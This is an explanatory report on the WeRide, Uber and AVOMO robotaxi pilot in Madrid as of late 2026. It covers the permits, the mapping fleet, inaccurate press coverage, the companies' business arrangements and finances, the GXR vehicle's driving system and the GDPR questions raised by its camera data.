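# The WeRide and Uber robotaxi pilot in Madrid

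## The Madrid pilot, from the June 2026 announcement to December 2026

The Madrid robotaxi pilot is a plan by three companies to sell rides in self-driving cars in the Region of Madrid, which includes the capital and the towns around it. WeRide, a Chinese developer of self-driving technology, supplies the driving system. Uber, the American ride-hailing platform, brings the passengers, and the Spanish fleet operator AVOMO runs the cars. The companies announced the plan on 2 June 2026 and said they expected to start the service later that year. In September they put about 20 vans on the road to map part of the region, with a person in each driver's seat. By late November there were no reports of a member of the public taking a ride.

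### What the companies announced in June

In the joint press release, WeRide (2026) described the project as "Spain's first commercial Robotaxi pilot" and named the regional government, the Comunidad de Madrid, as a partner. Passengers are to book through the Uber app, and the first cars will carry trained "vehicle operators". WeRide, Uber and AVOMO committed to adding "hundreds of Robotaxis" as the fleet meets "key performance milestones". Fully driverless commercial service across core urban areas depends on the same milestones.

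The release doesn't define the milestones or give a date for reaching them. Its legal statement makes the plans subject to regulatory approval and frees the companies from any duty to update them. *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid*, from the European technology publication TNW, reports that the companies also disclosed no precise launch date, initial fleet size or fare. For 2026, they committed only to starting before the end of the year, through the Uber app, with a trained person in the car. They set no deadline for expanding the fleet or operating with an empty driver's seat.

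Madrid is the fourth of 15 cities in an agreement between WeRide and Uber, which want to add the other 11 by 2030. The models are Abu Dhabi and Dubai, where WeRide says the two companies already run commercial services with nobody at the wheel. WeRide expects to repeat that success in Madrid "efficiently", but it is selling the technology, and as of June its cars had not begun testing on Madrid's streets.

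### The basic terms

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and is driven by software, with or without a safety operator on board. Under this definition, the planned Madrid service would be a robotaxi service from its first day, even with a person in every driver's seat.

A Level 4 automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe stop without human help. These conditions, called the operational design domain, cover the roads, areas, hours, weather and speeds in which the system is designed to drive. A domain might include certain districts of a city by day and night but exclude heavy snow. A Level 4 system should not drive outside its domain, so the area and conditions of a service matter as much as the number of cars.

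An on-board safety operator is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes over when needed. The companies call this person a "vehicle operator" or "vehicle specialist". Level 4 describes what engineers designed the system to do, so a Level 4 car can still have a safety operator. "Driverless" should mean that the driver's seat is empty. Much of the confusion about Madrid comes from treating "Level 4" and "driverless" as if they meant the same thing.

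VTC is Spain's licence category for pre-booked cars with a driver, and Uber, Cabify and Bolt all use it for ride-hailing. A passenger who orders a robotaxi in the Uber app may notice little difference from ordering a VTC until the car arrives, but the licence category presupposes a human driver.

### From the announcement to the first drives

On 10 September, three months after the June announcement, the companies said that Spain's national traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), had granted them their first permit, which covers testing and mapping in the Madrid region. According to TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit for Level 4*, the first phase uses 20 vehicles, each supervised by a specialist on board. The companies now expect to start commercial operations "by the end of 2026", provided that they complete their preparations and reach the necessary operational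 and regulatory milestones.

Data collection began almost immediately. Lamor (2026) reported in *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta*, published in the Spanish business daily Cinco Días on 20 September, that the first drives had taken place about a week earlier. About 20 black vans, each with a driver and covered in cameras, sensors and radars, were driving through neighbourhoods in a zone of roughly 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas, a town just north of Madrid, and Hortaleza, a district in the city's north-east. They collected information on road signs and markings, the surroundings, the layout of the roads and the behaviour of other drivers.

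The zone that Lamor described covers 25 square kilometres north of the historic centre. That is large enough for a useful test, but it is a small part of the region. In June the companies had spoken of driverless service across "core urban areas", and in September of testing in high-demand parts of Greater Madrid. The zone is for gathering data, and the companies are not obliged to open their paid service on the same streets. Still, riders probably won't be able to cross the city in one of these cars at the end of the year.

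The number of vans deserves the same caution. Even 200 cars, the lowest figure that "hundreds" could reasonably mean, would be ten times the test fleet. WeRide counted about 600 vehicles in its entire Middle East fleet this autumn, after building it up over several cities. The permit announced in September covers only preliminary work, which the companies listed as mapping, route validation (checking that the cars can handle the chosen routes) and operational readiness testing. Lamor also reported a warning from the DGT that it will take a long time to get from these tests to the market.

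### The autumn, and the position in late November

In October, the companies still aimed to launch by the end of the year, according to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026), a 22 October article for the car-industry news service Gasgoo. They first had to finish their operational preparations and meet the applicable regulatory requirements, and the article gave no opening day. It also used the term "operating license", attributed to WeRide, for the September permit, which it then described as permission to deploy and test vehicles on public roads. The term could easily lead a hurried reader to conclude that the companies already had the right to sell rides.

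WeRide used the same wording a month later in *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its unaudited third-quarter results, published on 20 November. In the summary of highlights, WeRide called the permit an operating licence that lays the foundation for commercial service in Spain. In the fuller entry on Madrid, it wrote more exactly that the licence authorises tests of its GXR vehicle and marks the formal start of mapping in the Madrid region, ahead of its first joint launch with its partners in Europe. The entry mentions no rides in Madrid and no launch date.

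This is reasonably good evidence that the service had not opened. WeRide reported no rides in Madrid, though it had every reason to tell its investors about paying passengers in a new European capital. Elsewhere in the same results it reported such things in detail, including an average of 21 orders a day for each of its robotaxis in China. The entry is about an event in September, however, so the vans may well have moved on from mapping to validating routes by 20 November.

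The most recent account of WeRide's services is 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), an article of 24 November on a Chinese news portal. It lists robotaxi services in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore, but not in Madrid. The article is based on the same quarterly results, so it adds only a little confirmation.

By 24 November 2026, the companies had announced a commercial service, obtained a permit for tests and mapping, and driven supervised vans in one part of the region. No available report mentions them carrying a paying passenger there. They had just over five weeks left in the year to complete the preparations, meet the outstanding requirements and open the Uber app to riders. On that evidence, a start in 2026 looks doubtful, but it was still possible because the June announcement set no minimum size. A few cars with safety operators on a few streets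 would satisfy it.

### Are the cars driverless?

The robotaxis are not driverless, and the companies do not plan for them to be when rides begin. Some coverage has reported otherwise. For instance, Business Travel News Europe's *Uber to launch robotaxis in Madrid with WeRide* says the "driverless service" is due to begin later this year. This conflates two parts of the June announcement. The service due this year will have operators on board, and the driverless service will follow at an unstated time if the fleet reaches its milestones. Xinhua's *China's WeRide to launch commercial robotaxi pilot service in Madrid* (2026) correctly reports that trained safety operators will stay in the vehicles during the initial phase, in line with Spanish rules.

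A second kind of error concerns timing. In June, three months before WeRide's cars received their Spanish permit, the columnist Enrique Dans published an article titled *Madrid, primera ciudad europea en tener coches autónomos reales circulando* ("Madrid, first European city to have real autonomous cars driving on its streets"). The headline was wrong, but in the text Dans (2026) described the plan fairly, writing that Madrid was about to become one of the first large European cities to experiment with real autonomous services.

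The companies are partly to blame for the headlines that now need correcting, since a journalist who took one quotation in the June press release at face value would have written the same thing. In it, WeRide's founder and chief executive, Tony Han, described "launching driverless Robotaxis in Madrid" as already demonstrating the company's ability to operate safely in complex conditions. Nothing had launched, and according to the same release, the opening phase would have human operators.

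### "Spain's first commercial robotaxi pilot"

The companies' own label for the project has held up better than the headlines, but almost every word in it describes the future.

Today's vans are test vehicles that gather data, so "robotaxi" will be accurate only once they carry paying passengers. "Pilot" suits a small, supervised beginning, but pilots normally have an end date or a test of success, and the June announcement includes neither. The project seems more like the first stage of a permanent business, and by October Gasgoo's article called it a "service", not a pilot.

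"Commercial" is the most important word in the label. It means that passengers pay, and together with Xinhua's phrase "open to the public", it distinguishes the plan from demonstrations for invited guests. It is also the least accurate part of the label, because the companies named no fare in June and the permit they obtained in September is for testing.

The DGT's permit is Spain's first national permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles, but the title of "Spain's first" robotaxi service will go to whichever company opens to paying riders soonest. WeRide and Uber appear to be ahead. *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* (Browning, 2026) reported on 20 October that their best-known rival, Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, plans to begin with manual driving and to offer rides in Madrid in 2027. WeRide and Uber could thus miss their own deadline by some weeks and still be first,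 unless another competitor moves faster than it has so far indicated.

A broader claim would be false, because automated vehicles had already carried passengers in the region. In January 2025 the regional government tested an automated city bus in Leganés, a town south-west of the capital. The Comunidad de Madrid (2025) announced a five-day run, from 27 to 31 January, on a 2.3-kilometre loop starting and ending on the Avenida Reina Sofía. The bus had room for 52 people. Afterwards the Comunidad de Madrid reported 1,200 passengers, or about 240 a day, and said that a driver on board could take control if necessary. But its announcement of the trial had called the bus "sin conductor" (without a driver), so the term was already being used loosely in Madrid before the robotaxi plan.

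The WeRide and Uber pilot can still be called Spain's first robotaxi pilot, because the Leganés bus was a short public-transport trial on one fixed loop. A robotaxi picks up a passenger who has ordered it and goes where that passenger wants, within its operational design domain. This is harder because the system must handle many routes and stopping places. The bus trial does mean, however, that the vans now in the north of Madrid are not Spain's first experience of automated passenger transport.

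A commercial robotaxi service opened in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, in April 2026, two months before the Madrid announcement and before Madrid had a test permit. TNW called it the first in Europe. Uber is also involved in the Zagreb service, through a partnership with the Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne. WeRide and Uber called Madrid their first *joint* entry into the European market. The word "joint" is necessary because Uber entered Zagreb with other partners and WeRide already offers robotaxi rides in the canton of Zurich.

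## What WeRide, Uber and AVOMO each do, and who pays

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO have divided the work in Madrid fairly clearly, but they have disclosed much less about the money, including who buys the cars and who covers the losses while every car still needs a person in the driver's seat.

### One ride, from the request to the depot

Passengers will book rides in the Uber app, and Uber will take the payment and send the car. The companies haven't described these steps in detail for Madrid, but Uber already sells self-driving rides in Austin, Texas. According to Fox Business' *Uber offering driverless rides in major Texas city*, riders there can opt in through the app's ride preferences to improve their chances of getting a self-driving car. They see the price in advance and pay the same as for UberX, Uber's standard service, or whichever similar category they ordered. They unlock the car and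 start the trip with their phones, and Uber doesn't ask for a tip.

WeRide's automated driving system controls the car, and its remote safety operators can help the system from outside the car but do not drive. The companies have not said which of them will employ the on-board safety operators in Madrid's first phase. AVOMO seems the most likely, since it runs the fleet and, according to Moove Cars' *Experts in sustainable urban mobility*, its parent group has more than 10,000 drivers.

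AVOMO is responsible for the car between rides. Fox Business reported that in Austin AVOMO handles the cleaning, maintenance, inspections and charging, and runs the depots. It also has to organise the small jobs a driver would otherwise do, such as wiping a seat or finding a lost phone.

### Who buys the cars

WeRide describes its strategy as "asset-light". It supplies the technology and support, while partners pay for the cars and run them. WeRide said in its third-quarter results that it works this way abroad, with local partners providing the fleet investment. The same model applies in Madrid, where WeRide said in the June announcement that established partners contribute "fleet investment and platform support".

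The platform is Uber's. The companies have not disclosed who owns the 20 test vans or who would buy the "hundreds" they have promised to add. AVOMO or its parent is presumably paying for the fleet, but Uber could also contribute, or a leasing company could own the vehicles.

The companies haven't published the revenue shares either, which determine who carries the risk. If WeRide sells the vans and charges a fixed fee, AVOMO loses money when they sit empty. If WeRide takes a percentage of each fare instead, it also earns less during a slow start. Uber could take on some of the risk by guaranteeing AVOMO a minimum income. Any of these arrangements would fit the description "asset-light".

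The model lets WeRide enter a new city without buying a fleet, but the fleet grows only if someone else considers the cars a good investment. Without a named buyer, the larger fleet promised in June is less certain than the promise suggests.

### AVOMO's work in Austin and Atlanta

AVOMO has run self-driving fleets since 2025. In the June announcement, WeRide said AVOMO ran around 400 vehicles in Austin and Atlanta with a team of more than 200 specialists. That fleet is about 20 times the size of the Madrid test fleet, so AVOMO should know how to keep robotaxis clean, charged and available.

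However, the cars AVOMO looks after in Austin are Waymo's, and Atlanta is part of the same partnership between Uber and Waymo. AVOMO's experience in those cities is therefore weak evidence about WeRide's van, which has different hardware and will break down in different ways. The driving record of those 400 cars is no evidence about WeRide's software.

AVOMO may also lose this work. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028* cites a Financial Times report of 25 July that Waymo is considering ending its partnership with Uber and has told Uber it will enter both cities independently. Uber says it will offer services there until May 2028. If Waymo ends the partnership, AVOMO will need either a direct contract with Waymo or other companies' cars to manage. Madrid gives AVOMO a second technology supplier, which probably matters more to it for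 now than the income from 20 vans.

### The Moove Cars Group, and a different company called Moove

AVOMO's parent, the Moove Cars Group, is a Madrid business. Moove Cars says it was founded in 2018, when it managed VTC fleets, and started working with Uber in 2021. It began expanding across Spain in 2023 and now operates in 13 Spanish cities. Moove Cars' *Driving the future* also lists Paris, Amsterdam, Rotterdam, Milan, Calabria and Atlanta.

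Moove Cars describes itself in *Urban Mobility Company in Madrid* as the largest VTC company in the city, with hubs to the north, south, east and west of the M-30 ring road. If AVOMO can use these hubs, it won't have to build a network of depots from scratch. The robotaxis would also compete with the group's own drivers.

The group's ownership is harder to establish. In August 2023 the official gazette of Spain's companies register, BORME (2023), published notice of a merger that combined 27 of the group's companies into one, Siargao Directorship, S.L.U. Manuel Puga, now the group's chief executive, chaired that company's board. The "U" in S.L.U. means the company has a single shareholder, but the notice doesn't name it. Vidal, in *CMS partner joins Moove Cars´ Board*, identified the owners as Jaime Castellanos, president of the investment bank Lazard, and Jon Riberas, co-owner of the car-parts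 maker Gestamp. That article is undated, and the owners may have changed since.

Uber may own part of the group, but this is unconfirmed. If it did, it would have an interest on both sides of the Madrid contract. The two have close commercial ties either way, and Vidal called Moove Cars Uber's main VTC partner in Spain.

Uber has invested in a different company, called Moove. According to PhocusWire, Moove launched in Nigeria in 2020, is based in Dubai, and finances vehicles for ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Just Auto put Moove's fleet at about 42,000 vehicles in 29 cities and listed Uber among its existing backers.

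The two are easy to confuse because both work with Uber and both look after Waymo's cars. Moove does so in Phoenix and Miami, and Kemp's *Moove and Waymo expand partnership to bring autonomous ride-hailing to London* announced that it would do the same in London. TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit* mixes them up when it says that the group AVOMO belongs to raised $250m in August at a valuation of $2.1bn. The other Moove raised that money, not AVOMO's group. The mistake makes the Madrid fleet look as if it had $250m of new funding behind it.

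### Fifteen cities by 2030

Madrid is one of 15 cities where WeRide and Uber intend, according to WeRide, to deploy a combined "tens of thousands" of robotaxis. At the end of October 2026, WeRide had just over 2,300 robotaxis worldwide. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, which is almost nine times as many.

WeRide's recent growth makes this more plausible. Its robotaxi fleet grew by 26% in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would pass 20,000 cars in about two and a half years. That would require nearly 18,000 more cars, and under the asset-light model, others would buy most of them.

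Uber offers WeRide's cars on its app and has also invested in the company, though the June announcement doesn't give the size of the investment. WeRide now calls itself Uber's largest self-driving partner outside the United States by number of fully driverless robotaxis on the platform. These ties give Uber a reason to want WeRide to succeed in Europe, but they don't oblige it to pay for the cars.

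WeRide and Uber also have a joint plan for Zurich, though Madrid is due to come first. WeRide already works in Switzerland with the Swiss national railway, and by the end of September it had counted more than 20,000 Level 4 trips there. It also runs buses at Zurich airport with no safety operator on board. WeRide therefore has some European experience to bring to Madrid, but it gained this outside its arrangement with Uber and AVOMO.

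### WeRide's finances

WeRide is growing fast and losing a lot of money. It reported unaudited revenue of RMB 321.5m ($48.0m) for the third quarter of 2026, up 88% on a year earlier. Robotaxi revenue passed RMB 100m for the first time, and over 90% of it came from abroad. The total was probably about RMB 107m, since robotaxi revenue grew 204% from RMB 35.3m in the same quarter of 2025.

Some of WeRide's foreign robotaxi revenue may come from selling vehicles to partners. If all of it had come from the Middle East, where the fleet was growing from about 400 cars to 600, it would amount to roughly $310 per car per day, which is a lot for WeRide to earn from its share of fares alone. The revenue discussion in the results does not separate vehicle sales from fees on rides, so the growth shows that partners are paying WeRide more, but not that they are making money.

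WeRide's loss for the quarter was RMB 310.0m ($46.2m), almost the same as a year earlier. 凤凰网财经's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) explained that WeRide had reduced this loss by reversing costs it had previously booked for the share awards of employees who then left. Its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay and changes in the value of financial assets, grew by 22% to RMB 336.5m. Research and development spending alone was 1.45 times revenue.

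At the end of September WeRide held about RMB 4.66bn ($695.5m) in cash, deposits and short-term investments. Its chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, said this would last more than four years under current plans. 凤凰网财经 calculated that these holdings had shrunk by about RMB 2.47bn in nine months, and at that rate the rest would last only 17 months. If WeRide instead spent no more each quarter than its third-quarter loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, RMB 246.4m, the money would last over four and a half years. Part of the fall in holdings was probably unrelated to daily operations, but WeRide did not publish its operating cash flow for the quarter, so Li's estimate is hard to check.

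A pilot with 20 vans won't strain a company with that much cash. Buying thousands of cars would, which is presumably a large part of the appeal of having partners buy them. Selling new shares to pay for a fleet has also become less attractive, because WeRide's American shares fell about 66% between the end of 2025 and 20 November.

### The claim about Guangzhou

WeRide says its robotaxis in Guangzhou, China, have reached positive "unit economics", meaning each car now earns more than it costs to run. If true, this would be the best evidence so far that the business can work. But 凤凰网财经 (Phoenix Finance) noted that the company had published no profit or loss per car. WeRide also hasn't explained whether the costs include buying the car, paying remote staff or a share of the engineering.

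The published figures are hard to reconcile with the claim. China produced less than 10% of robotaxi revenue, or at most about RMB 11m in the quarter. WeRide has around 1,700 robotaxis outside the Middle East, presumably most of them in China. Even if only 1,000 were working there, each would have earned WeRide about RMB 120 ($18) a day. WeRide reports 21 rides a day for each car in China, so it would have earned less than RMB 6, or under a dollar, per ride.

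Innocent explanations are possible. WeRide may record only its own share of the fares, or many of the cars may not be in paid service yet. Guangzhou could also be doing much better than WeRide's other Chinese cities. But the claim needs supporting figures, particularly because WeRide has been imprecise about breaking even before. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it wrote that a driverless permit in Abu Dhabi was "enabling unit economics breakeven" for the fleet. In a post about the same quarter, it wrote that its Abu Dhabi services were "on track" to break even, which means they had not yet done so.

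### One car's day in Madrid

The rough calculation below shows why the on-board operator matters so much to the business. The companies have not published the fare, wages or vehicle price for Madrid, so these and the other amounts are assumptions. Two of the assumptions are based on real figures. The number of rides is close to WeRide's average in China, and the number of depot staff follows AVOMO's ratio in the United States.

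The car is in service 12 hours a day. Labour costs €15 an hour, including the employer's social contributions. The van costs €60,000 and lasts five years.

| Daily item | Assumption | With on-board operator | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 20 rides at €15, after tax | €300 | €300 |
| Uber's share | 20% of fares | −€60 | −€60 |
| The van | €60,000 over five years | −€33 | −€33 |
| Depot staff | One full-time worker for two cars | −€36 | −€36 |
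| Charging, parts, insurance, rent | Lump sum | −€35 | −€35 |
| Remote support | One person for ten cars | −€18 | −€18 |
| On-board operator | 12 hours at €15 | −€180 | none |
| **Left over** | | **−€62** | **€118** |

The car loses €62 a day with an operator on board and has €118 a day left without one. That €118 must cover WeRide's technology fee and any profit for AVOMO. The table omits the fee because nobody has published it, so the real loss on a supervised car would be larger.

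Most of these numbers could be far off. At €12 a ride, for example, the supervised car would lose €110 and the driverless one would have €70 left. At the original fare, the supervised car would need 26 rides a day to break even before WeRide's fee, compared with 11 for the driverless one. WeRide's best day for a single car in China was 33 rides, so 26 is possible, but it would be high for a new service in its first months. The €180 gap between the two columns is much more certain, because it depends only on the operator's hours and wage. A driverless car could also work longer than 12 hours without adding an operator shift.

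On these assumptions, a fleet of 20 supervised cars would lose about €450,000 a year, which three companies of this size can accept in order to learn. A fleet of 200 would lose about €4.5m a year, on top of the €12m needed to buy the vans. An investor would have little reason to pay for those cars until they could run without operators, so the companies' undisclosed milestones probably include removing the operator, or at least a firm prospect of doing so.

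## The vehicle, its driving software and the data it collects

The Madrid pilot uses the GXR, an electric van that WeRide introduced in October 2024 and builds with Farizon, the commercial-vehicle brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely.

### The GXR

On its product page, WeRide describes a five-seater just over five metres long with a top speed of 120 km/h. A safety operator sits in the driver's seat, presumably leaving four seats for passengers. The doorway is 1.83 metres wide because the design hides the pillar that normally stands between the front and rear doors.

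The van has more than 20 sensors. At the launch, WeRide said these include cameras, lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and a positioning unit that combines corrected satellite signals with motion sensors. Lamor also reported radars on the Madrid vans. Radar works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog. WeRide says the van can detect objects up to 200 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 14 seconds at 50 km/h and six seconds at top speed.

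The GXR's computer has changed since the launch. The original, HPC 2.0, could perform more than 1,300 trillion operations a second. Gullapalli (2025) reported in *WeRide and Lenovo introduce HPC 3.0 platform for L4 autonomous vehicles* that its successor uses two Nvidia Thor chips. WeRide says the new computer can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second. The lidar is changing too. The version of the GXR due for production in 2026 gets two new lidar models from the supplier RoboSense, according to AutoTechInsight's *RoboSense's advanced digital lidar selected for WeRide and Farizon's Robotaxi GXR*. The companies haven't said which version is in Madrid. If it is the new one, WeRide gained much of its earlier driving experience on different hardware.

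Backups matter more once the driver's seat is empty, because nobody can take the wheel. The GXR uses the steer-by-wire system of the Farizon SuperVan, which sends steering commands to the wheels electronically. AutoTechInsight reported that the GXR has backups in its chassis, computing units and brakes, so that one broken part does not disable the van. WeRide advertises eight "redundancy systems", but its product page doesn't list them.

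The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International put the failure rate of the HPC 3.0 computer at below 50 per billion hours of operation, or less than one in 20 million hours. It also gave a mean time between failures of 120,000 to 180,000 hours, which is more than 100 times shorter. The first figure probably covers only dangerous faults that the backups miss, and the second covers any fault. If so, a fleet of 20 vans running 12 hours a day would have a computer fault every 16 to 25 months. A fleet of 200 would have one every 50 to 75 days, so a large fleet needs a routine for handling faults.

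WeRide has not published a price for the GXR. In its results for 2025, it said that parts for the upgraded model cost 15% less, but did not give the amount. Besides the van, partners pay a fee that combines a fixed minimum with a share of the upside, according to WeRide's annual report for 2025.

### Getting past a double-parked van

WeRide's annual report lists five modules in its automated driving system: localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. A double-parked delivery van, a common problem in Madrid, illustrates how such modules generally work together. In this example, a GXR is driving at 30 km/h down a street with one lane in each direction, and the van is stopped in front of it.

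Localisation means working out exactly where the GXR is. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to put the van in the wrong lane. The system therefore corrects the satellite signal and compares the kerbs, walls and signs around the van with a stored high-definition map. Tall buildings and tunnels weaken the signal, and roadworks can make the map out of date overnight.

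The perception software identifies objects in the sensor data. The GXR should easily detect a large stationary van, but telling whether the van has parked or is waiting in a queue is harder. Hazard lights and an open rear door suggest a delivery, while brake lights and a row of cars ahead suggest a queue. Spanish traffic rules let a driver go round a stationary vehicle even where overtaking is forbidden, but not if the vehicle has stopped because of traffic. If the GXR mistakes a queuing van for a parked one, it could move into the oncoming lane alongside a line of waiting cars.

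The system also has to predict what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. The delivery driver may step into the road, and an oncoming scooter may give way or speed up. The software evaluates several possibilities for each, but it can't predict the movements of a person its sensors haven't detected, such as someone hidden behind the parked van.

The planning software then compares the options: wait, edge forward or pass. Suppose passing means driving 30 metres in the oncoming lane at 15 km/h. This takes about seven seconds, during which an oncoming car at 30 km/h covers 60 metres, so the GXR needs at least 90 metres of clear road. Its sensors can reach more than twice as far, but they can't see through a delivery van, so the GXR has to edge out for a better view, much as a human driver would. If the software passes too readily, the GXR may meet another car head-on, but if it is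 too cautious, traffic builds up behind the GXR until the delivery is finished.

Control software converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking, and keeps correcting them as the van moves. A wet road or worn tyres can make the van respond differently than the software expects. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the GXR can still abandon the manoeuvre if a pedestrian appears.

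In practice, the modules are less separate than this account suggests. WeRide combines an "end-to-end" model, a neural network that learns from examples to turn sensor data into driving decisions, with a layer of fixed rules because, it says, end-to-end models alone may not suit every situation. A learned model can handle events that no rule covers, such as a delivery driver waving the car past. Engineers can inspect the fixed rules, which can block a dangerous action regardless of the model's output.

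The annual report doesn't explain how WeRide settles conflicts between the two, which would matter on this street. A strict rule against crossing a solid line would leave the GXR stuck, while an exception for parked vehicles would apply only if the model classified the van as parked.

### What the mapping and route validation produce

The vans in the north of Madrid are collecting data mainly to build a high-definition map, which normally records each lane, kerb, stop line, sign and traffic light. They also record how people in Madrid drive, and WeRide can use these recordings to train and test its models.

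Route validation normally follows. The system drives the planned routes with an operator ready to take over, and engineers note where it hesitates, brakes hard or needs help. They can then change the software, alter the route or leave a street out. The operational design domain consists of the remaining streets and the hours and weather in which the system can handle them.

WeRide has some experience of mapping roads in Europe. Immo Invest's *Pilot project for intelligent automated mobility is progressing* (2025) reported in August that people were driving two cars with WeRide technology through the Furttal, a valley near Zurich, to create a digital map. Training and test phases were to follow. WeRide says the Swiss roads office granted it a driverless permit in November for an operating area of 110 kilometres. If three months was enough to go from mapping to a driverless permit in the Furttal,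 a supervised start in Madrid by the end of 2026 is at least technically plausible.

The comparison is limited, partly because the Furttal differs from central Madrid. ASTRA, the Swiss roads office, describes the Furttal cars as converted Nissan Ariyas, so WeRide's Swiss experience is mostly with a vehicle whose size and braking differ from the GXR's.

Much of the system that works in Abu Dhabi carries over to Madrid, including the hardware and the ability to recognise a pedestrian, but it still needs this preparation because local signs, road layouts and driving habits differ. On a Spanish roundabout with several lanes, for example, drivers are supposed to leave from the outside lane, but some cut across from the inside. Software designed on the assumption that everyone follows the rule will predict those cars' movements wrongly. WeRide sells "localization services" that adapt its vehicles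 to specific roads, which suggests that it cannot simply copy its Middle East service to Madrid.

Simulation can shorten the work. WeRide says its simulator, GENESIS, builds virtual cities within minutes and compresses millions of kilometres of road testing into days. Engineers could use it to repeat the double-parked van scenario with hundreds of different drivers, pedestrians and weather conditions. But they need recordings of people in Madrid before they can make the virtual drivers behave like them.

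### What remote staff can do

When the system can't resolve a situation, a remote safety operator might look at live video, confirm that a delivery van has parked and approve a path around it. The GXR would still steer and brake itself, mainly because the video reaches the operator with a delay. At 30 km/h, a car moves about four metres during a half-second lag.

It is unclear whether WeRide's remote staff ever drive the cars. In the privacy section of its annual report, WeRide mentions emergencies "such as remote driving scenarios", in which staff need live video from outside the car. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts the Furttal project's data and describes local "teleoperation stations" from which people can intervene if something goes wrong. Either phrase might refer only to moving a stranded car at walking pace, which is much less risky than driving it through traffic. The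 companies have not explained what remote staff in Madrid will be able to do.

One remote worker now looks after 40 cars in WeRide's Chinese operations, up from ten in 2024. At €15 an hour, this would cut the cost of remote help over a 12-hour day from €18 to €4.50 a car. The worker has an average of 90 seconds per car per hour, so they can't watch each car for danger and must rely on alerts. That works while requests arrive one at a time, but if a demonstration closed several streets in Madrid, many cars could need help at once.

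### When the system or its connection fails

The minimal-risk manoeuvre is the safe stop that a Level 4 system must make by itself after a fault or when it leaves its operational design domain.

In general, the system first detects the problem, such as a failed lidar or rain too heavy for the sensors. It then checks what still works and switches to backup parts if necessary. If it can still steer and detect other traffic reliably, it looks for a place to pull over. If not, it slows down in its lane and switches on the hazard lights. Braking gently from 50 km/h takes about seven seconds and nearly 50 metres, so the backups have to keep working for at least that long. Once the car has stopped, remote staff can speak to the passengers and send someone to collect it.

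The GXR can brake and steer without a mobile signal because its driving software runs on the van's own computer. But without a connection it can't get remote help, and it might meet an obstacle that it can't get past alone. A cautious design would let it continue to a suitable stopping place and wait there. The companies haven't published their rule for Madrid, including how long a van may keep driving without a connection.

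A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street may protect its passengers but block an ambulance, and stopping in a tunnel exposes passengers to traffic from behind. During the supervised phase, the on-board safety operator can usually drive the van out of the way. Once there is no operator on board, a member of AVOMO's staff may have to travel to the van.

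### What the cameras record

WeRide says its vehicles collect data including exterior and interior video, location, driving commands, fault warnings and the behaviour of human drivers. AWS put the volume at about one terabyte per vehicle per day in the Furttal. At that rate, the 20 Madrid vans would produce around 600 terabytes a month.

Recognisable faces and number plates are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to recording on Madrid's streets wherever the supplier has its headquarters. The companies need a legal basis for filming and cannot ask every pedestrian in Hortaleza for consent, so they will most likely rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their need for the data against people's privacy. They may collect only the data they need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

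The GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before anyone starts monitoring public places on a large scale. Digitec, a Swiss online retailer, wrote in its magazine that Switzerland's similar law requires the same assessment for robotaxis, and that the assessment must show who can access the data and for how long.

People in the street have a right to know who is filming them and why. IAV, a German engineering company, explains in its privacy notice, *Datenschutzhinweise Kamerafahrten* (2025), that its test cars film other road users to develop detection systems and simulate typical traffic. People in Hortaleza need the same information in Spanish. They also need to know which of the three companies sharing the work in Madrid to contact if they want a recording deleted.

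WeRide's main safeguard is to anonymise the video. It says its vehicles automatically disguise faces and number plates before the data leave the car, and that it then deletes the original clips. It also says that only authorised staff can view and retrieve "these video clips", so some originals may be kept for a while. In emergencies, staff may watch live video that has not been anonymised, but WeRide says it does not keep this footage.

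Automatic anonymisation can miss faces, so the Furttal project has a web application for checking that recordings have been anonymised before anyone uses them in WeRide's software. A similar independent check in Madrid would be more convincing than a general assurance from the supplier.

Cameras in the cabin can record who travelled, with whom and in what condition. The privacy policy for WeRide's own app, WeRide Go, covers in-vehicle cameras and sensors, but it is for the Middle East (WeRide, 2026). Passengers in Madrid will book through Uber, and they need to know before their first ride how long each company keeps the video.

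### Where the data are stored

In the privacy section of its annual report, WeRide names a data centre in Guangzhou for data from China and one in California for data from the United States, but none for Europe. It says it does not transfer personal information or mapping data across borders between the places where it operates. Taken literally, this should keep the Madrid recordings out of China, but it does not establish where they are stored or who runs the servers.

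Under the GDPR, giving an engineer in Guangzhou remote access to a recording from Madrid can count as a transfer of data to China, even if the recording stays on a server in Spain. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the companies would need additional legal safeguards.

The Furttal project's organisers chose to host the data in Switzerland, send live video to control stations there and train the AI models on computers in the Zurich area, so WeRide's technology can evidently work with local storage. The Region of Madrid, as a partner in the pilot, could ask for the same arrangement.

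### Concerns about a Chinese supplier

The Wire China's *The Roadblock Facing China's Self-Driving Vehicles* argues that the success of companies such as WeRide abroad will depend on whether they can calm concerns about how they handle data. *Smartphones on wheels*, a report on Chinese connected cars in Europe by the Warsaw research institute OSW, discusses concerns about the remote takeover of vehicles, the collection of sensitive data about their surroundings and the extraction of conversations or biometric data from inside them.

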